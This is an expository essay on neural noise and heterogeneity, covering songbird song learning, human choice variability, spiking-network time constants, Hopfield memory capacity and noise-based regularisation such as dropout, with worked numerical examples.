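In *No facilitatory effects of transcranial random noise stimulation on motion processing*, Edwards, Ruhde and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat a study in which 16 people saw motion better on the side opposite the stimulated part of the brain. On that side, people could judge the direction of moving dots when about 10.5 percentage points fewer of the dots moved together. Edwards and colleagues published their plan in advance and tested 42 people, enough for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect they were looking for, which they calculated from the original data. People did 1.2 points worse on the side that should have improved, a difference well within chance. Sham stimulation and noise over the forehead gave much the same results.

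The failure could be due to differences in method, such as larger electrodes. Edwards and colleagues also suggest that their current of 1.5 milliamps may have been too strong, since other work had found 0.75 to 1 milliamp best. But they measured the current from crest to trough, whereas Potok and colleagues measured it from zero to the peak. On the same scale, their current equals the dose at which Potok's participants did best. The comparison is rough because the two studies stimulated different areas and used different tasks, but it gives little support to the idea that the noise was too strong. Almost any failure can be reconciled with a theory that predicts a benefit only at the right dose, unless experimenters test several doses and check the best one on new data.

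The positive results may not depend on randomness either. According to *Contrast detection is enhanced by deterministic, high-frequency transcranial alternating current stimulation*, a regular 80-hertz wave helped 28 people to see faint patterns as much as random noise did. Noise helps by pushing weak signals over the threshold, and a regular wave can do the same. If a triangular wave that swings between −0.9 and 0.9 is added to the input of the detector with a threshold of 1.0, the signal of 0.8 makes the input move between −0.1 and 1.7, and it is above the threshold for 39 per cent of each cycle. Without the signal, it never reaches the threshold. The wave gives a difference of 0.39, better than the 0.32 that random noise gives at its best.

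### How songbirds practise

Variation has a clearer role in learning by trial and error. An animal that always does the same thing cannot find out whether something else would work better.

A young male zebra finch learns to sing by copying an adult. At first its song varies a lot from one attempt to the next, but over several weeks it settles into a fairly exact copy. Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005), in *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, traced this variation to LMAN, a small area at the front of the brain that sends signals to the area controlling the song muscles. They injected LMAN with a drug that blocks spikes. When the birds sang again, usually within an hour or so, their songs were nearly the same each time. The average score for how much each syllable varied fell from 0.46 to 0.26, lower than for an adult singing alone. The variation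 had returned by the next day.

Neither damage nor the injection itself caused the effect. A second, shorter-acting drug reduced the variation for a shorter time, and injections into a different area just over a millimetre away made no difference. Recordings also showed that LMAN neurons fired differently each time a bird sang the same song. The average correlation between a neuron's spikes on two attempts was 0.05, compared with 0.90 for neurons in the adult motor area. When Ölveczky and colleagues blocked the type of receptor that carries most of LMAN's input to the motor area, the song again became less variable, but the syllables stayed much the same.

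The rest of the bird's brain presumably had as many unreliable synapses as before, yet the song hardly varied, so the ordinary noise in the motor pathway was too small, or averaged out too well, to produce much exploration. This suggests that birds explore because they have a circuit that produces variation and sends it where it is needed, not simply because their synapses are noisy. Within LMAN, the variation could still start from random vesicle release that the circuit amplifies, or from chaotic activity that needs no randomness. Ölveczky and colleagues left both possibilities open.

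The brain also controls how much of this variation reaches the song. Raising activity in LMAN makes the song more variable and lowering it makes the song less variable, according to *Bidirectional scaling of vocal variability by an avian cortico‐basal ganglia circuit*. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* reports that LMAN is more active when a male practises alone than when he sings to a female, and his song varies least when he sings to her. The variation also falls as a bird grows up. In *A neural circuit mechanism for regulating vocal variability during song learning*, the input from LMAN to the motor area stayed largely the same during this period. The motor area lost many of its other inputs and strengthened those that remained, which probably made it less sensitive to LMAN. Neuroscientists have not shown comparable control over the noise of cortical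 synapses.

### Whether birds need the variation to learn

Permanent damage to LMAN in a young bird leaves it with a simple song that stops changing too early. This fits the idea that birds need variation to learn, but the lost variation may not be the cause. The damage also deprives the motor area of chemicals that help its synapses develop, and the synapses there mature within days.

Evren Tumer and Michael Brainard tested the use of variation more directly in 2007, in adult Bengalese finches whose songs had already settled. A computer detected one syllable and played a burst of harsh noise whenever its pitch was on the wrong side of a limit. The birds soon shifted their pitch to avoid the bursts. Suppose a bird sings the syllable at an average of 3,000 hertz with a standard deviation of 30, and a burst follows every attempt below 3,000. The attempts that avoid the noise average about 3,024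 hertz, so a bird that repeats what worked will raise its pitch. If its pitch never varied, every attempt would have the same outcome, and the bird would have no better pitch to repeat.

This resembles the learning rule that Feng and Du proposed, in which a synapse keeps a random change if the result was good. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* (Saravanan, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier experiments showing that birds need intact dopamine signals to learn to avoid the bursts. Its own experiments showed that loss of dopamine also disrupts learning when birds hear their own song at a shifted pitch through headphones.

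In 2009 Aaron Andalman and Michale Fee showed that LMAN biases song as well as adding variation to it. They used noise bursts to make zebra finches shift their pitch over a day, then silenced LMAN. The pitch immediately fell back towards its old value. LMAN had therefore been pushing the pitch in the direction that avoided the bursts, and the motor pathway took over the change about a day later. There was already a hint of this in the earlier recordings, where 13 of the 17 LMAN neurons that Ölveczky and colleagues identified as sending signals to the motor area did not fire entirely at random.

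Silencing LMAN removes both the variation in a bird's song and the correction the bird has learned, so if the bird then fails to learn, either loss could be responsible. Separating them would require removing the random part of LMAN's signal while leaving the correction in place, which nobody knows how to do. Tumer and Brainard's experiment is better evidence that variation itself matters, because the bird could only compare pitches it actually sang.

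### Whether variable people learn faster

In 2014 Howard Wu, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues looked for a similar link in people. In one task, participants moved their hands towards a target and received a score for how closely their path matched a hidden shape. People whose movements varied more in the direction of that shape before training learned faster. The same was true when a robotic arm pushed people's hands off course and they had to compensate. Training also made people's movements vary more in the directions that mattered for the task.

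Kang He, Konrad Kording and colleagues disputed this in 2016. In their own experiments, variability sometimes went with faster learning and sometimes with slower. When they combined many published studies, they found no overall relation between variability and learning speed.

A standard model of error correction shows how both results can be right. Suppose a learner corrects a fraction K of the error after each movement. The best fraction depends on two kinds of variation. One, with variance q, is a real drift in what the learner needs to correct, such as changes in the muscles from one movement to the next. The other, with variance r, is random error in the movement or in seeing its result. After many movements, the best K satisfies

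K²/(1 − K) = q/r.

If q is 0.1 and r is 1, the learner should correct 27 per cent of each error. Raising q to 1 increases this to 62 per cent. Raising r to 4 while keeping q at 0.1 lowers it to 15 per cent, because a larger share of each error is now accidental and not worth correcting. Both changes make the movements more variable, but raising q speeds up learning and raising r slows it down. A person's total variability is therefore a poor guide to how fast that person should learn.

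The model applies to tasks in which people see how far and in which direction they missed. They can work out what to change from that error, without random variation. The argument for exploration is much stronger when people receive only a score, with no direction. Even then, a correlation between variation and learning across people does not show that the variation caused the learning, because people who learn fast may also experiment more or pay more attention to the task.

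### Noise in human choices

People also give different answers when they face the same decision twice. In 2016, Jan Drugowitsch, Valentin Wyart and colleagues tried to work out how much of this variation comes from the senses, the response, and the thinking in between. Participants saw a series of tilted striped patches and judged which of several categories the whole series came from. Varying the length of the series helps separate errors in combining the evidence, which can happen at every patch, from slips in pressing the button, which happen once per decision. Varying the number of categories separates misperception from miscalculation, because misperceiving a patch affects the evidence for every category together, while miscalculations can affect each one separately.

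Drugowitsch and colleagues also repeated the same series later in the experiment. A person who uses a wrong but consistent method gives the same wrong answer both times, while someone who makes random errors on 20 per cent of trials disagrees with their earlier answer on 32 per cent of repeats (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). By this test, random errors in combining the evidence accounted for about two thirds of the noise in people's choices. Beck and colleagues had argued that most variable behaviour comes from imperfect methods, and this result limits how far that can be true in this task. But anything that differs between the two repeats counts as random in this test, including changes in mood or attention.

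Choices between gambles show a similar pattern, even though the numbers are on paper and there is almost nothing to misperceive. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people reversed their choice about 25 per cent of the time when two gambles had similar average payoffs, but only 2 to 5 per cent of the time when one was plainly better. For example, a 15 per cent chance of £30 and a 10 per cent chance of £10 is better than the same amounts with the chances swapped. Slips of the finger would be equally common in both cases, so most of the inconsistency must come from the way people weigh the options.

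In 2019 Charles Findling, Wyart and colleagues applied the same idea to learning from rewards. Participants chose repeatedly between options whose payoffs slowly changed. People sometimes choose an option that has recently paid less, and psychologists usually call this exploration. Findling and colleagues instead proposed that people update their expectations imprecisely. If Q is the expected payoff of an option and R the payoff it gives, then

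new Q = Q + α(R − Q) + ε,

where α sets how fast people learn and ε is a random error whose typical size is proportional to the surprise, R − Q. If the error is usually about half the surprise, an expected payoff of 60 and an actual one of 62 produce an error of about 1 point. An actual payoff of 20 produces an error of about 20. This model fitted people's choices better than models without the noise, and it attributed most of the apparent exploration to errors in updating.

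### Whether noisy thinking is useful

Noise that grows with surprise could help in a changing world. While payoffs are stable, the noise stays small and the learner sticks to the best option. After a sudden change, the noise is large and the learner soon tries something else. In 2021 Findling, Nicolas Chopin and Etienne Koechlin showed by simulation that a simple learner with this kind of noise can do nearly as well as the best possible learner, even though it never estimates how quickly its surroundings are changing. However, they compared it mainly with more complicated learners. A simple learner without noise that learns faster after a surprise might do equally well, in which case noise would be only one way to get a flexible learning rate.

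Sanborn and colleagues propose that noise is central to human intelligence. Part of their evidence is that this noise differs from random static. In one experiment, a participant tried to press a key every three seconds, a thousand times in a row. Most changes from one interval to the next were small, but there were far more very large ones than a bell curve would produce. Each interval's length also depended on intervals long before it, and large changes tended to cluster.

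They think that this pattern comes from sampling, which Maass applied to networks of neurons. On their account, the mind holds one hypothesis at a time, makes a small random change to it, and compares the two. It always accepts the new hypothesis if it is likelier. Otherwise, it accepts it with a probability equal to the new hypothesis's probability divided by the old one's, so it would move from a hypothesis with probability 0.4 to one with probability 0.2 half the time. After many steps, it has spent time on each hypothesis in proportion to its probability. Successive answers resemble each other because each step is small. A version that runs several searches at once and sometimes swaps between them also produces the rare large jumps, though perhaps not as extreme as people's.

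This method fits the pattern of people's errors, which is good evidence that the errors are not simply the sum of many independent slips. It is weaker evidence for sampling in particular, because Sanborn and colleagues have not yet applied their model to the tasks in which Drugowitsch and colleagues measured the noise.

Even if the mind works by sampling, variation in its answers still hurts performance in many tasks. Suppose the better of two answers has a probability of 0.7. A person who follows one sample will choose that answer 70 per cent of the time. A person who follows the majority of three independent samples will choose it 78 per cent of the time, and with nine samples this rises to 90 per cent. An exact calculation would give the better answer every time. Random steps make the search possible when an exact calculation is too hard, but the person still does better by taking more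 samples and answering more consistently. There are exceptions, such as a penalty shoot-out, where a player gains by being unpredictable.

There is some evidence that the brain might adjust the noise in choices to suit its needs, a question the songbird experiments answered for song. In the 2019 experiment, the size of people's errors in updating was correlated with how much their pupils widened, which suggests that the chemicals that control alertness also influence the noise. But people also become less consistent when they have to hurry or hold something else in mind, and neither is a good reason to explore. Sanborn and colleagues attribute this to people taking fewer samples under pressure. If so, much of the extra variation comes from a shortage of time and attention, and the brain would reduce it if it could.

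## Whether unequal neurons compute better than equal ones

Differences between neurons of the same type persist, so the rest of the brain can learn to account for them, which it cannot do with noise. This heterogeneity is therefore more likely than noise to help the brain compute. Whether it does depends on the task and on how well the best set of identical neurons would perform.

### Ten neurons with one threshold or ten

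Suppose ten neurons receive the same signal x, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 11, and each fires if x exceeds its threshold. If every threshold is 5.5, either all ten neurons fire or none does, so their output shows only whether x is above 5.5. If the thresholds are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, the number of neurons that fire ranges from 0 to 10, so the output distinguishes eleven levels of x.

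Noise can have a similar effect in identical neurons when each neuron has its own noise, as in McDonnell and Abbott's main example. The physicist Nigel Stocks described this effect in 2000 and called it suprathreshold stochastic resonance, because it works even if the signal is strong enough to cross the threshold without noise.

To see how much noise helps, let each neuron's noise be equally likely to take any value between −5.5 and 5.5. A neuron with a threshold of 5.5 then behaves as if it drew a new threshold between 0 and 11 at every moment. If the receiver makes the best possible guess at x from the number of neurons that fire, its typical (root-mean-square) error with N neurons is

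11/√(6(N + 2)).

| Ten neurons | Typical error in x |
|---|---|
| All thresholds at 5.5, no noise | 1.59 |
| All thresholds at 5.5, independent noise | 1.30 |
| Thresholds scattered at random from 0 to 11, then fixed | 0.62 |
| Thresholds evenly spaced from 1 to 10 | 0.29 |

The two middle rows have the same spread of thresholds, but the error is half as large when the thresholds stay fixed, because the receiver can learn where each one is. With this noise, it would take 240 identical neurons to match the ten with evenly spaced thresholds.

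Noise and heterogeneity are partly substitutes, so a population with plenty of one gains less from the other, and a noisy brain does not necessarily benefit from unequal thresholds. In 2006, McDonnell, Stocks and colleagues worked out the best thresholds for noisy populations. With little noise, the best thresholds were spread out. As the noise grew, they merged into fewer groups, and above a certain level they were all equal.

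The benefit also depends on the task. If the brain only needs to know whether x is above 5.5 and there is no noise, one neuron with that threshold is enough.

Ordinary artificial networks already have this kind of heterogeneity, because training separately adjusts each unit's offset b, which acts as its threshold. The open question for engineers is whether units should also differ in other ways, such as how long they retain their input.

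### Neurons that forget at different speeds

A neuron's membrane leaks, so the effect of an input on its voltage fades. After a time t, the fraction left is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the neuron's time constant. After 60 milliseconds, 5 per cent of the effect remains if the time constant is 20 milliseconds, and 55 per cent if it is 100 milliseconds. Neurons with short time constants are good at registering when an input arrived, and those with long ones are good at adding up inputs over time.

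In *Neural heterogeneity promotes robust learning*, Perez-Nieves, Leung and colleagues (2021) trained spiking neural networks to test whether a mixture of unequal neurons helps. The units in these networks communicate by brief pulses, as most neurons do. Backpropagation doesn't work directly on them because a unit either spikes or doesn't, so a small change to a connection usually leaves the output the same. The researchers used a common workaround, surrogate gradient descent, which replaces the abrupt jump with a smooth slope when calculating corrections to the connections.

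They compared four versions of the network. In one, all neurons had the same time constants, and training changed only the connections. In another, each neuron had random time constants that stayed fixed. In the last two, training adjusted the time constants as well, starting from either equal or random values. The table gives the percentage of test examples that each version classified correctly.

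| Task | Equal, fixed | Random, fixed | Trained from equal | Trained from random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.4 | 97.5 | 96.6 | 97.3 |
| Pictures of clothing | 80.1 | 87.9 | 79.7 | 87.5 |
| Hand gestures | 76.9 | 79.5 | 81.2 | 82.1 |
| Spoken digits | 71.7 | 73.7 | 82.7 | 81.7 |
| Spoken commands | 49.7 | 53.7 | 56.6 | 60.1 |

Training the time constants helped most with speech, where timing matters a lot, and did not help with handwritten digits, where it hardly matters. Gestures fell in between, and the mixed networks were better at distinguishing movements that cover the same space in a different order, such as clockwise and anticlockwise circles.

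Random differences in time constants added only 2 points on spoken digits and 4 on spoken commands, while training the time constants added 7 to 11. On pictures of clothing, by contrast, random starting values added about 8 points and training the time constants added nothing. But the clothing scores were uncertain by 7.4 points for networks that started with equal values, compared with 0.1 for the others. Random starting values probably prevented some training runs from going badly wrong, rather than making every network better.

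Perez-Nieves and colleagues searched all the uniform time constants for spoken digits and compared the mixed networks with uniform networks that used the best ones, so the gain on that task did not come simply from better average values. The extra time constants added only 0.23 per cent to the number of adjustable values, so the increase in that number is unlikely to explain the gain either. The paper describes the search only for spoken digits, however, so some of the gain on other tasks might come from better average values.

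Enough equal neurons can match unequal ones. Another group had reached 83.2 per cent on spoken digits with 1,024 neurons that shared the same time constants, using artificially varied training data. Perez-Nieves and colleagues reached 82.7 per cent with 128 unequal neurons and no extra data. Since every neuron in such a network connects to every other, the larger network has 64 times as many connections between neurons. This comparison suggests that diversity reduces the number of neurons and synapses needed, but not that it makes possible something equal neurons cannot do.

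Diversity among neurons helps when it gives a network something that its connections cannot already provide. Varying the neurons' thresholds and the voltage to which they return after a spike made no appreciable difference, because in this model either change is almost the same as rescaling the voltage, which training can do by changing the connections.

### Whether the match with real neurons means anything

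After training, most neurons had short time constants and a few had long ones. The distributions were similar across repeated runs of a task, whatever the starting values, and resembled published measurements from the mouse cochlear nucleus, mouse visual cortex and human temporal cortex. Perez-Nieves and colleagues think the brain probably uses such differences, through either learning or evolution.

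The resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because a quantity that is the product of many independent influences tends to have this lopsided shape whether or not it serves a purpose. If the number of ion channels, the size of the cell and the leakiness of its membrane each vary a little and multiply together, noisy development would also produce many small values and a few large ones. The 172 cells from the cochlear nucleus also belonged to several types, so some of their spread reflects specialisation rather than differences among cells of the same type. Perez-Nieves and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out noisy development as the cause.

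The evidence would be stronger if the distribution in each brain area matched the best distribution for that area's task. The measured distributions differ between areas, as the trained ones do between tasks. But nobody can yet determine the best distribution for a given area without a detailed model of the area and the task it performs.

### Random differences as insurance

Random differences between neurons helped more when the network was tested in conditions it had not been tuned for. Perez-Nieves and colleagues trained networks on spoken digits at a range of speeds, then tested them at speeds outside that range. On speech slowed almost fourfold, networks with varied time constants were right 47 per cent of the time, about 7 points more than uniform networks. Guessing would give 5 per cent. Random time constants were enough to produce this advantage. Training them improved accuracy at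 the best speed but did not help at new speeds.

In a further test, they chose the initial time constants and learning settings that worked best for speech at normal speed, then trained and tested at other speeds without adjusting the time constants. Uniform networks did badly when the speech was much slower. Networks with a wide range of time constants did well at every speed, though slightly worse than uniform ones at normal speed. Adding a few slow neurons to an otherwise uniform network gave results in between.

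A mixed population therefore has some useful neurons for most tasks, though for each task some of its neurons are useless. An animal that meets the same conditions every day would do better with neurons tuned to them, but one that cannot predict its conditions has reason to accept a small loss of accuracy in exchange for some protection.

The same pattern appeared with FORCE learning, a method that feeds a network's output back into it and continually corrects that output. Its success depends on two settings, the strength of the network's fixed random connections and the strength of the learned feedback. Perez-Nieves and colleagues picked the settings that best reproduced a zebra finch call with 1,000 neurons, then changed the number of neurons and kept the settings fixed. The uniform networks made large errors as their size moved away from 1,000, and the largest ones had neurons firing near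 their maximum rate and could not learn. Fully mixed networks did well at every size tested.

Zhang and Cui (2025), in *Neural heterogeneity as a unifying mechanism for efficient learning*, extended these tests to differences in the neurons' background input, the strength of their connections, and how completely their voltage resets after a spike. With FORCE learning, each difference alone widened the range of settings that worked. Differences in background input lowered the smallest usable G from 3,000 to 1,000 in some cases. Combining all three differences let the network learn across the whole tested range. A uniform network could also learn adequately, but only with carefully chosen settings.

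Zhang and Cui's other results are less convincing. One experiment used reservoir computing, which keeps the connections inside the network fixed and trains only an output unit that combines the neurons' activity. The uniform network failed completely, and adding any one of the three differences made it work. But every neuron received the same brief input and connected to every other neuron in the same way. Under those conditions, identical neurons do nearly the same thing, so the output unit has little more than one signal to use. Random wiring would probably have fixed the problem too, and real brains never have perfectly regular wiring.

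Their evidence on the voltage reset has a different weakness. In the reservoir experiment, the average reset mattered, but the spread around it made no visible difference, so a uniform network with the right average should have done just as well.

For the classification tasks, Zhang and Cui trained the connections with surrogate gradient descent. A mixture of all three differences raised accuracy from 65.0 to 69.5 per cent on spoken digits and from 44.0 to 49.2 per cent on spoken commands. Differences in background input alone produced most of this gain. The best mixed network was still less accurate on spoken digits than the uniform network of Perez-Nieves and colleagues, which scored 71.7 per cent with a simpler neuron model. Zhang and Cui attribute their lower scores mainly to their more realistic neurons. If so, the choice of neuron model affected accuracy at least as much as the diversity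 did.

### Holding a signal and transforming it

Diversity among neurons can also be harmful. In *Neural heterogeneity controls computations in spiking neural networks*, Gast, Solla and Kennedy (2024) varied the thresholds of simulated cortical neurons and gave the networks two tasks. They based the amount of variation on published recordings, in which the standard deviation of thresholds within a single cell type ranges from about 1 millivolt to more than 10.

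One task was to remember a location. The neurons formed a ring, and stimulating one section made the neurons there fire. In a nearly uniform network, that section kept firing after the stimulus ended, so the position of the activity recorded where the stimulus had been. A more varied network also kept firing, but unless the stimulated section was narrow, the activity spread around the ring and the location was lost.

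Memories of this kind need a network that can stay in either a quiet or an active state after the same input. A simplified calculation shows why diversity makes that harder. Suppose each neuron is active whenever its input exceeds its threshold, let r be the fraction of neurons that are active, and suppose that full activity adds J millivolts to every neuron's input. With an outside input I, the network settles where

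r = the fraction of thresholds below I + Jr.

The network can have two stable states only if a small rise in r makes enough further neurons active to produce a still larger rise. This requires many neurons with thresholds close together. Gast and colleagues used a Lorentzian distribution, a bell-like curve with long tails, whose half-width Δ sets the amount of diversity. Its highest density is 1/(πΔ), so two states are possible only if

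J > πΔ.

With a half-width of 0.2 millivolts, as in the nearly uniform network, the neurons need to add only 0.63 millivolts to one another's input. With a half-width of 1.5 millivolts, as in the more varied network, they need to add 4.7 millivolts. In the full model, too, the range of inputs that allowed two states shrank and then disappeared as diversity increased.

The second task was to turn a brief pulse into an arbitrary time-varying signal. Gast and colleagues trained only the output unit. The error fell as diversity increased, whether the network was quiet, firing steadily or oscillating. In a uniform network, a pulse makes many neurons fire together and then rest together, which leaves the output unit few distinct signals to combine. Varied neurons respond at different times, which gives it more signals to combine. The responses of varied networks also depended less on the network's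 state when the pulse arrived, so their output was more consistent between trials.

The second result comes from a network with random, fixed connections between the neurons. Training those connections might give identical neurons different roles, which might shrink the advantage of built-in diversity. Perez-Nieves and colleagues trained the connections in their model and found that varied time constants still helped, but varied thresholds did not.

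Variation among inhibitory neurons had a different effect. When their thresholds were nearly the same, they fired in synchrony and imposed a rhythm on the excitatory neurons. When their thresholds varied, they provided steadier inhibition, and the excitatory neurons behaved much as they would have without them. Gast and colleagues suggest that uniform inhibitory neurons could reset a circuit or clear its memory, and that varied ones could adjust its overall activity. They conclude that more diversity is better for some circuits and worse for others. They expect brain areas that store a location as a patch of activity to have relatively uniform excitatory neurons, unless other mechanisms compensate.

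### Lost diversity and seizures

The two stable states that help a network hold a memory can also be dangerous. A network that can be either quiet or very active may jump between these states after a small change in its input, and some neuroscientists think seizures begin in a similar way.

In 2022, Scott Rich, Taufik Valiante and colleagues recorded from pyramidal cells in surgically removed human cortex, and compared cells from areas that generate seizures with cells from areas that do not. The cells from seizure-generating tissue differed less from one another. In a simulated network with this lower diversity, rising input caused a sudden switch to intense, synchronous firing, whereas activity increased gradually in a network with the higher diversity.

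This is some of the most direct evidence that diversity matters in a human brain, but it does not show whether the neurons lost their diversity before the seizures began. Seizures, drugs, or whatever injury led to the epilepsy might have made the neurons more alike. The simulation shows that lost diversity could be enough to cause sudden synchrony, not that it did so in these patients.

Axel Hutt, Rich and colleagues (2023) mathematically analysed the stability of a network with balanced excitation and inhibition. When a slow outside signal pushed the network towards higher activity, identical neurons became more excitable and their firing more correlated, both signs of approaching instability. Diversity among the neurons limited these responses and made the network less sensitive to changes in its size and in the number and strength of its connections. The mechanism resembles that in the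 simplified calculation, since neurons with spread-out thresholds start firing a few at a time.

Diversity does not prevent synchrony in every model. Gast and colleagues mention a model with only excitatory neurons in which diversity made synchrony easier to reach.

In 2010, Krishnan Padmanabhan and Nathaniel Urban gave the same fluctuating input to mitral cells from the mouse olfactory bulb, which pass on signals about smell. Each cell responded differently, and varied groups of cells carried about twice as much information about the input as groups of copies of one cell. The variety also made the cells' spikes less correlated. Because these were real neurons, the result does not depend on a modeller's choice of diversity, but the groups existed only in the analysis and their cells did not interact.

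### Why uneven networks store fewer memories

The older view that diversity harms memory comes partly from the Hopfield model, a network introduced in 1982. It stores a pattern of activity by strengthening connections between neurons that are in the same state and weakening connections between neurons in different states. Each neuron follows the combined input from the others, and a network that starts with a damaged version of a stored pattern usually restores the original.

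For a neuron with K incoming connections in a network that stores P random patterns, the input pushing it towards the correct state is about √(K/P) times the typical size of the interference from the other patterns. With 1,000 connections and 100 patterns, this ratio is 3.2, and the neuron goes wrong about 0.08 per cent of the time. If half of the neurons instead have 500 connections and the other half 1,500, the average is still 1,000, but the poorly connected neurons go wrong 1.3 per cent of the time and the others almost never. The overall error rate is about eight times higher, because adding 500 connections to an already accurate neuron prevents far fewer errors than removing 500 causes.

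*Maximizing Memory Capacity in Heterogeneous Networks*, by Kaining Zhang and Gaia Tavoni of Washington University in St. Louis, extends the theory to networks with any arrangement of connections, whose neurons may differ in how often they are active in the stored patterns. Differences in either connections or activity generally lower the number of memories the network can hold. But the network retains its maximum capacity if the two are correlated, so that neurons active in more patterns have more incoming connections.

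The likely reason is that the neurons have unequal amounts to learn. A neuron that is active in half of the patterns has to store one bit per pattern. One that is active in only 5 per cent has to store about 0.29 bits per pattern, because its state is easier to guess, so it needs fewer connections. A network wastes capacity when it gives neurons more connections than they need. This can happen in an uneven network, and also in a uniform one whose neurons differ in how much they have to store. Random diversity therefore harms this kind of memory, but diversity that matches each neuron's connections to the amount it stores need not do so.

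This result concerns the largest number of patterns that a network can store accurately, and the answer changes if some errors are acceptable. Kim, Park and Kahng (2016), in *Enhanced storage capacity with errors in scale-free Hopfield neural networks*, studied networks in which a few neurons have very many connections and most have few, as in some real nervous systems. These networks stored far more memories than fully connected ones but recalled them with mistakes, which became more important as the connections became more uneven. The highly connected neurons kept recalling correctly long after the others had failed. Whether this is better memory depends on how much of a pattern the animal needs to recover.

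### Varied suppression in visual cortex

Neurons in visual cortex also differ in how they combine several things in view. When two images appear together, a neuron usually responds less than the sum of its responses to each alone, an effect neuroscientists call normalization. Song, Ruff and colleagues (2026), in *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model*, measured its strength by dividing the sum of the responses to each image alone by the response to both together. A value of one means the neuron simply adds, and higher values mean the images suppress each other's effect. If a neuron fires 20 spikes a second for one image, 10 for the other and 15 for both, its value is two.

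Most neurons in Song and colleagues' simulation of the middle stages of monkey visual cortex had values between one and two, as real neurons do. Much of the variation came from differences in how much inhibition neurons received. To reduce this variation, they built a second network in which every neuron had the same number of incoming connections, then compared the Fisher information in the two networks.

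Small samples of neurons from the more varied network carried more information about an image's contrast. The difference shrank as the samples grew, because both networks approached the limit set by their input. Both carried about the same information about orientation. With natural photographs, the more varied network had the higher capacity: a simple readout could separate more images with the same number of neurons. This advantage remained at every sample size tested.

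Song and colleagues also found that neurons with strong normalization carried more information per spike than those with weak normalization, at least in small groups. A network in which every neuron normalized strongly might therefore beat the varied one. The second network does not test this, because its neurons all had the same number of connections but were not set to the best level of normalization. The varied network beat a more uniform network, but it might not beat the best uniform one.

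### How much diversity is best

In The Transmitter's *Finding neuroheterogeneity's sweet spot* (2026), the journalist Natalia Mesa reports that theorists long thought diversity among neurons was bad for memory but now see it as useful in the right amount. Rich told Mesa that researchers usually assume identical neurons because diversity makes the mathematics unwieldy. In *How Heterogeneity Shapes Dynamics and Computation in the Brain*, Dahmen, Hutt and colleagues (2025) argue that sorting neurons into types is not enough, since no two neurons of a type are identical. They compare these differences to what physicists call disorder, the fixed irregularities in a material that can change how the whole material behaves.

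There should be a best amount of variation between neurons, with thresholds spread as widely as the signal and no wider. If the ten neurons had thresholds of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, only the lowest would fall within the range of the signal. The typical error would be 2.75, compared with 1.59 for ten identical neurons with a well-placed threshold.

Noise adds a reason to limit diversity, because neurons that respond alike can average out one another's noise. Shreejoy Tripathy, Urban and colleagues found this trade-off in 2013 by decoding the same stimulus from groups with different amounts of diversity, using statistical models fitted to recordings of individual mitral cells. Varied groups did better than uniform ones, but the best groups were not the most varied.

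For memory, the best amount of inequality between neurons can depend on how long the memory must last. A ring of neurons can store a direction as a patch of activity. If the ring is perfectly even, the patch can sit anywhere, but noise makes it wander. If its typical error grows as 5√t degrees, where t is the time in seconds, the error reaches about 16 degrees after ten seconds. If the connections are instead uneven, so that the patch settles into the nearest of 12 evenly spaced positions and stays there, the typical error is 8.7 degrees however long the delay. The even ring is therefore better for delays shorter than three seconds and the uneven ring for longer ones.

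This differs from Gast and colleagues' result, in which diversity made the patch spread and the location disappear. They varied thresholds at random, whereas here the unevenness is regular and lies in the connections. The effect on memory depends on which property varies and how the variation is arranged, so there is probably no single best amount of diversity for neurons in general.

The existence of a best level of diversity also doesn't show that real brains have it. The best evidence so far comes from mitral cells, but there researchers chose the stimulus and the decoder. A stronger test would change how much neurons differ in a living animal while keeping their average properties the same. Gast and colleagues point out that cells of one type can carry different receptors for chemicals such as dopamine, so the brain might adjust its own diversity by releasing these chemicals. If it does,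 diversity should fall in circuits that have to hold a location and rise in circuits that have to transform a signal.

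## Whether noise makes artificial networks more robust

Engineers can switch off the noise in an artificial network after training, so they can separate the effect of noise on learning from its effect on a network already in use. Most studies of noise and robustness in these networks use image recognition, where robustness is easy to measure.

### Noise as a penalty on large weights

Take a unit with one input x and one weight w, whose output wx should match a target t. If training adds random noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ² to the input, the expected squared error becomes

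(t − wx)² + w²σ².

The first term is the error without noise. The second grows with the weight because a larger weight magnifies the noise, so training produces a smaller weight than it would without noise.

A smaller weight helps when there are too few training examples to estimate the right weight accurately. Suppose the right weight is 1, every input is 1 or −1, and each target contains a random error with variance 1. A weight fitted to n examples then has an error with variance 1/n, and training with noise multiplies that weight by 1/(1 + σ²). The table gives the average squared error on new inputs with the training noise turned off.

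| Noise variance in training | Error after 4 examples | Error after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

A little noise lowers the error by a fifth with four examples, but the same noise makes the error more than four times as large with a hundred. Engineers call the benefit seen with four examples regularisation, meaning a change to training that discourages a network from fitting chance patterns in its data.

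Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that something similar holds for networks in general. If the noise is small, training on noisy inputs has about the same effect as adding a penalty of σ² times the sum of the squared slopes of the output with respect to each input. The network learns to respond less steeply, so a corrupted input changes its output less. But the penalty itself is not random, so an engineer could add w²σ² to the error directly and get the same weight without any noise.

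Making a unit less sensitive to its inputs also weakens adversarial changes, but they remain much stronger than random ones. Halving all the weights of a unit with 10,000 inputs halves the effect of both, so an adversarial change still has about 100 times the effect of a random change of the same size.

### Dropout

Dropout, which Nitish Srivastava, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues set out in full in 2014, switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. The surviving units send proportionally stronger signals to make up for the missing ones. If each unit drops out with probability d, a linear unit that receives inputs xᵢ through weights wᵢ gains an expected error of

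(d/(1 − d)) Σ wᵢ²xᵢ².

This is the same variance formula as for unreliable synapses, with d as the failure rate. At the usual setting of d = 0.5, the factor in front is 1.

The penalty is smaller when a network spreads its reliance over many units. Suppose the target is 1 and each input unit sends a signal of 1. If the network uses one input, the best weight under dropout is 0.5 and the expected error is 0.5. If it uses ten, the best weight for each is 1/11 and the expected error falls to 0.09. A network trained this way also copes better with damage, because it loses only a tenth of its signal when one of the ten inputs fails.

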